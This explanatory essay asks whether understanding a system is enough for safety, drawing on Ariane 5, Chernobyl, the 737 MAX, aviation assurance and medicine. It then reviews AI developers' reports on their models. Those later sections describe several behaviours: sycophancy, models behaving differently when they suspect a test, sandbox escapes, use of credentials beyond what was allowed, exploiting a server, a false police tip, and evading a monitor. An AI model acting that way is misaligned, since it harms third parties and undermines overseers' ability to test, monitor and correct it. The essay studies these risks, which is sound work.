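Anyone who knew both the sensors and the code could have predicted the crash, but apparently no one person knew both. This problem could easily arise at an AI company where one team studies a model's features and another builds the tools the model uses. It can happen even if the machine isn't hostile. It may be among the easier problems to solve, since an AI system could read every test report and every line of code together.

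### Old software on a new rocket

Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (European Space Agency, 1996), the failure began in the system that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. That system's software was almost the same as the software that had worked well on the agency's previous rocket, Ariane 4.

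One function in this software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that controllers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, might have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5. When the number became too large, the computer shut down, as its specification required after any error. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated an error report as flight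 data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had examined this conversion years before. They found seven variables that might become too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about the horizontal speed for Ariane 4. But the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, and nobody tested the system against it. When investigators simulated the real trajectory after the explosion, the same failure occurred.

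The inquiry board calls the missing protection a design error, so the software was flawed even on Ariane 4, where it did no harm. Its engineers could explain every line, yet their explanation led them to the wrong conclusion under new conditions. This counts against moving too easily from the first premise of the argument for sufficiency to the second. AI developers put the same model to new uses all the time. Nobody can list everything an AI system would encounter if it had power over people, whereas the rocket's engineers could have written down the new trajectory and tested the software against it on the ground.

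### A flaw that specialists had reported

Reactor operators slow the chain reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In an emergency they lower all the rods at once. In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

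The effect was dangerous only if operators had raised nearly all the rods, as they had on April 26, 1986, during a test on Chernobyl's Unit 4. A Soviet commission later calculated that with the equivalent of seven rods left in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Specialists had known about the flaw for more than two years before the accident. They discovered it in late 1983 while starting up Unit 4 and a reactor in Lithuania, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that includes the commission's findings. The project's scientific manager warned that the flaw was extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised design changes, but did not make them. Proposed limits on how many rods operators could fully raise never took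 effect. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The operators knew that they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought this was to spread the power evenly. They did not know that too few rods made the reactor unstable.

The IAEA's advisers say that nobody may ever know whether the control rods triggered the accident. Steam bubbles in the cooling water could also speed up the reaction, and a pump failure might have been enough to cause a similar accident. Chernobyl's designers did not fully understand the reactor, since their documents wrongly said that steam would slow the reaction in normal operation.

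Chernobyl is still strong evidence against taking for granted the fourth premise, that designers who foresee a catastrophe can and will prevent it. The control rods could be improved, and after the accident engineers built a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds instead of about 18. But the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. AI companies work under different laws and more public scrutiny, but they too are under pressure to release their products.

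### Pilots with four seconds to react

Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing added software called MCAS to make its 737 MAX feel to pilots like earlier 737s, and that in each of two crashes a single failed sensor caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

MCAS was a simple mechanism, but its safety depended on pilots recognizing a malfunction and reacting in time. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, Boeing assumed they would do so in about four seconds, although its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in simulators. Fortune dates one of those tests to 2012, six years before the first crash. The test pilot concluded that the malfunction could be catastrophic.

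Other people who needed this knowledge did not have it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it and that pilots had no information about it. Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. The staff took this as evidence that the rules needed repair.

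The designers' worst mistake was about how people would behave, which they could not have learned by studying the software. Many plans for AI similarly rely on a person stepping in when something goes wrong. Boeing's example suggests that developers should measure how quickly people step in and accept the result. Even a fast average response would not be enough with a system that acts against its designers, because the system could wait for a moment when the person was slow.

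### Bugs around a proof

Formal proofs should leave fewer gaps than ordinary engineering, but they don't rule out bugs. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, so the proofs seem to have worked. Confining the remaining bugs to a small amount of surrounding code is a large improvement when the concern is ordinary faults, because engineers know where to look. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who needs only one bug and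 also knows where to look.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about disasters but seldom about flights on which nothing happened. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects fail, and that investigators find a serious misunderstanding behind every failure. If half of the 990 successful projects had a similar misunderstanding, only about 2% of the projects with one failed. Someone who read only the reports on the failures could wrongly conclude that such misunderstandings usually cause failure. The Ariane inquiry board notes that in a program of that size, reviews catch thousands of problems that could have caused a failure.

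The four accidents therefore show how partly understood machines can fail, but not how often. The safety record of a whole industry is better evidence of frequency, and commercial aviation's record is very good. Aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of no more than about one per billion flight hours, and they think the industry's safety record justifies its methods.

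Those methods include understanding the aircraft in great detail before it flies and learning a great deal more afterward. Airlines report incidents as well as accidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the planes keep flying. Aviation is therefore good evidence that understanding helps, but weaker evidence that understanding alone would have been enough, because the industry also learned from decades of crashes.

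### What assurance adds to testing

In critical systems engineering, assurance is the process of justifying confidence in a system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account of this tradition, testing alone cannot support a claim of one failure per billion hours, because the test would take more than 100,000 years. If a system has run for some time without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even.

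Knowing a system's design makes a much shorter test informative. Suppose engineers study a system, become 95% confident that it has no faults, and then run it for *n* hours without a failure. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty system survives *n* hours. The chance that the system is faulty, survives the test and then fails in the next *n* hours is 0.05 × *q* × (1 − *q*), which is never more than 0.0125. Dividing this by the chance of passing the test shows that a system that passes has at most about a 1.3% chance of failing in the next *n* hours, compared with 50% for a system that nobody has studied.

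Bloomfield and Rushby would then let a few copies operate for a year, use that year's experience to support a larger number the next year, and so on. This reasoning has two weak points for AI. It requires someone to justify the 95%, and it relies on the future resembling the past. A system that behaves well only until it gets a chance to behave badly would break the second condition, so its good early record would be misleading.

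The tradition also requires engineers to show that any part of a system not derived from its requirements can do no unacceptable harm. In ordinary software, such parts might be unused functions in a library. Ariane 5's alignment function, which served no purpose after liftoff, shows why the rule matters. The rule is unusually hard to satisfy for a neural network because nobody derived any of the trained weights from a requirement, so it applies to practically the whole network.

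Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the strictest kind of assurance about a component requires understanding it. They conclude that this understanding is currently infeasible for AI based on machine learning, and they consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicine seems to show that a technology can be safe before anyone understands how it works. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, points out that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses, when the leading theory was that bad-smelling fumes spread disease. Doctors still prescribe tricyclic antidepressants for depression and nerve pain with only hypotheses about why they work. Doctors have also used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still do not fully know how these drugs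 cause unconsciousness.

Doctors have predictive understanding. They know from trials and long experience what a given dose will probably do, and anesthetists watch each patient's breathing and heartbeat in case the prediction is wrong. Scherer argues that society can accept drugs whose workings are unexplained because testing would very likely expose hidden dangers, and he expects courts to demand more extensive testing of AI for the same reason.

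However, testing has missed serious dangers. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Even a careful trial can miss rare side effects, so regulators continue to monitor a drug after they approve it, and withdraw it if it harms too many patients.

Medicines are good evidence that people can use something safely, by ordinary standards, without knowing how it works. This is consistent with what Bloomfield and Rushby say about aircraft, because the standard for a useful drug is much less strict than one failure in a billion hours. Drugs are also unusually well suited to testing, because many similar patients are available, a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, and a drug that harms some patients does not prevent others from stopping its use. A capable AI system may lack the last two advantages.

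### Guarding a system instead of trusting it

For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the hard-to-understand component as little as possible. Simpler components, which they call guards, monitor it while it runs and step in when it breaks a safety rule. A guard can itself contain some AI, as long as a still simpler guard monitors it. The chain ends with conventional software that engineers fully understand, so the plan still requires understanding, but only of the guards.

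If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and the guard independently misses one error in a million, a dangerous error gets through once in a billion uses. But the guard often needs information about its surroundings. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which is best done with machine learning, so the guard has the same problem as the AI it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different kinds of detectors and dividing the car's surroundings into narrow sets of conditions that are easier to check.

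The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the guard's blind spots. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes fails to recognize a bicycle. But a system trying to get past the guard would look for the one case in a million that the guard misses, and once it found that case, it could use it every time.

### When there may be no second attempt

Aviation and medicine both became safer partly because people survived the failures and studied them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an approach based on recovering from failures does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. They suggest that the risk of extinction might call for a limit of about one failure in a trillion instead of one in a billion, though they describe all such figures as speculative.

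They propose using the same methods on early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before a dangerous system reaches a critical stage. This is probably the most useful thing AI developers can take from older industries, but those industries have often ignored their warnings. Before the Chernobyl disaster, accidents at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl unit in 1982 had revealed major weaknesses in the design. Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash, and a second crash followed less than five months later.

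Minor misbehavior in weaker AI systems could provide similar warnings about stronger ones. But unlike a control rod, which behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching, an AI system working against its developers would have a reason to make its near misses look like normal operation.

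## What AI developers knew before release, and what followed

AI companies have published accounts of what they knew about some of their models before release and what they did about it. These accounts bear on the fourth premise of the argument for sufficiency, that designers who foresee a catastrophe can and will repair the system or refuse to deploy it. None of the flaws they describe came close to causing a catastrophe, so the accounts are evidence of how companies handle smaller dangers.

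### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several scores. One score might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together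 weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the main score favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 2 points, while users' ratings favor the flattering answer by 3. If the main score makes up 80% of the reward and the ratings 20%, the honest answer earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point more. If each makes up half, the flattering answer earns half a point more.

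Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried it on a small number of users, and had experts talk to the model. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update, but some of the experts felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec discourages it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' reactions than to the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

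The trial with users was poor evidence about sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. OpenAI had trained the model to please users, so a sycophantic model could score well on those ratings.

The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when quantitative results are good.

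OpenAI had a suitable standard and a vague warning, but no explanation of what the model had learned. The episode is therefore weak evidence about designers who understand their system well, and better evidence that a company can receive a warning without having an agreed way to act on it. The quick withdrawal worked because the harm built up over days and an earlier version was available.

### Looking inside a model before releasing it

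Anthropic now studies a model's internals when it assesses a release. An early example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed that it recognized a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, about 13% of the time. It generally behaved unusually well after doing so.

Anthropic's researchers found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic released the model but acknowledged that it could not rule out that this awareness partly accounted for the low rates of deception in its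 tests.

Anthropic again found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, behaved somewhat better when it suspected it was being tested. Upstox reports that the company thought it could still learn about important problems, partly because it also had interpretability tools and observations from pilot use.

The April 2026 findings about Claude Mythos Preview were more worrying. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its staff could use the model as an agent. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), reports that the model's internal activity during forbidden actions regularly showed signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed none. The researchers found no coherent hidden goals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk as very low but higher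 than for previous models.

Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. The company released it anyway and, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in a correction, rated the alignment risk as very low. Judging a known flaw tolerable is consistent with the fourth premise, which applies only to catastrophes. But the decision depended on how much harm the flaw might do, which the internal evidence could not establish.

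The rating rose to "low" with the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### The assessment of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, along with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could solve most scenarios only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

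This drop has two possible explanations. The model may have become more willing to respect limits, or it may have become better at recognizing a trap. Anthropic also had an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts from a separate behavioral audit. A judge then scored how strongly the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts with a clear link:

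| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Awareness of a test linked to a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5.1, although the two models' awareness scores were almost the same. This suggests that greater awareness was not the main reason for the improvement. But the comparison is rough, because the two columns come from different tests, and a model could be better at spotting one kind of test than another.

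Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low, based on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of the model's internal use, and tests by outside organizations. The rating is a judgment with no numerical bound on the probability of such behavior, so it does not guarantee safety.

Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but saw a danger in how Anthropic argues for it. The company starts from its case for the previous model and asks what has changed. Each change may look too small to matter, even if together they would invalidate the original case.

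### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and might act differently when it doesn't, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. For those situations, developers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time.

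This calculation assumes the worst case, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. The important questions are how often the suspicion changes its behavior and in which direction. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic published little about either question for Mythos 5.2.

A model's suspicion that its situation isn't real can make it behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would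 harm real people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about being tested heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use.

Internal evidence can reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of the same outside summary as *Section 4a*, reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test without saying so. Researchers can also suppress the features related to this suspicion and see whether behavior changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. If it doesn't, developers have more reason to trust their tests. But the researchers may have suppressed only some of the features involved, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks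 its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Developers who do not trust their tests could instead monitor a model's actions after release. UK AISI's results suggest that this is getting harder too. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

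Redwood Research proposes measuring how well a model could evade an audit and using the result to decide how much to trust the audit. The relevant abilities include a model's ability to notice a test and to control what it writes in its reasoning. If a model has enough of these abilities, a clean audit is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude models that had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

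The model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic read the transcript as suggesting that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the instructions were partly at fault, and a test for deceptive intent might have found nothing.

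Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after the model sent it, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The tip had never reached investigators because the police website marked it as spam, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable."

Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query its server directly. Anthropic knew about the general tendency by June, when it described Mythos 5's reckless actions in service of users' goals. But it did not anticipate everywhere the tendency would show up, and its monitoring missed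 the police tip for more than two months.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic learned of the tip, it ended the automated process that had sent it and added a validation step to future tests. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, began changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that after earlier incidents that summer, the company had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Cutting off the internet is a dependable precaution in tests because it doesn't require understanding why a model persists, but customers want agents that can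 use the internet.

### Competition, cost and authority

Chernobyl's designers knew about a flaw in its control rods and left it in place. AI developers have incentives that could lead them to leave known flaws in their systems.

Competition is the most familiar one. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. It then released three more Mythos models by November. Anthropic rated the risk of each as low or very low, so this does not show that it released a model it considered dangerous. But a developer can evidently believe that its industry is moving too fast and still keep pace with it.

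A company loses revenue when it withholds a model from customers, and it can lose even more by withholding the model from its own researchers. Zvi cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. If that is right, a company that stopped using AI for a month would make one month's progress instead of 1.9 months' worth. That loss would be immediate and certain, whereas the harm the company hoped to avoid might never happen.

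Even people who recognize a danger may lack the authority to act on it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, the results did not directly block releases, and the expert testers could only report their impressions. OpenAI has since changed this, which suggests that giving people authority is easier than reducing competitive pressure.

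The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said the model had not reached this threshold. Zvi objected that the estimated speedup of 1.9 times had a margin of error that extended to about 2.3. A day after the release, Anthropic updated a financial filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

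In September 2026, the leaders of AI companies, including Amodei, signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding." Under such an agreement, the company that built a model decides whether to release it.

### When developers held a model back

Developers have also acted on what they knew at some cost to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair important software first. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi compares this with OpenAI's decision years earlier to delay the release of GPT-2, and argues that Anthropic had a much more definite danger in mind, since a public release would have let anyone with a credit card attack nearly all the world's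 software.

This is good evidence that a company will give up sales to avoid a serious danger. But this danger was easy to recognize and demonstrate, because the model could find real flaws. A hidden tendency to seek power would be harder to demonstrate, so the case for withholding such a model would be easier to dispute. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview heavily internally while withholding it from the public, and internal use is also a kind of deployment if a model might work against its developers.

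OpenAI paused the limited access it had given its staff to the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers told the model to post a result only on Slack, but it spent more than an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI's safety tests before deployment had missed this behavior. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that can stop a session.

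In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who saw it as a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own progress. Zvi gives OpenAI credit for this but objects that retraining and monitoring may have addressed only the symptoms, not the underlying cause. If the model still tends to get around restrictions when it can, a more capable successor may do so in ways that the monitor misses. Fixing such a tendency is technically much harder than pausing a model.

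While training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models.

### Limits of the published record

All these developers understood their models only partly, so every warning was open to doubt. OpenAI could tell itself that its testers were reacting to a change of tone, and Anthropic could reasonably judge that signs of concealment in a few situations did not amount to a hidden goal. Nobody has observed what a company does when it can fully explain a system and confidently predicts that it will cause a catastrophe. Such a company would have less doubt and more reason to hold the system back, but it would face the same rivals and costs.

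Most of the record also comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk update on Mythos Preview, though it gave the full text to some reviewers. Outsiders often have to work from the documents companies publish. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting is but does not test the models.

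This selection could distort the picture in either direction. A company may never disclose that it abandoned a dangerous model during training, or that it released a model despite an internal warning. The record therefore cannot show how often developers act on what they know. Even the people affected may not notice an incident. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files for 81 days and learned what it was only because Anthropic told them.
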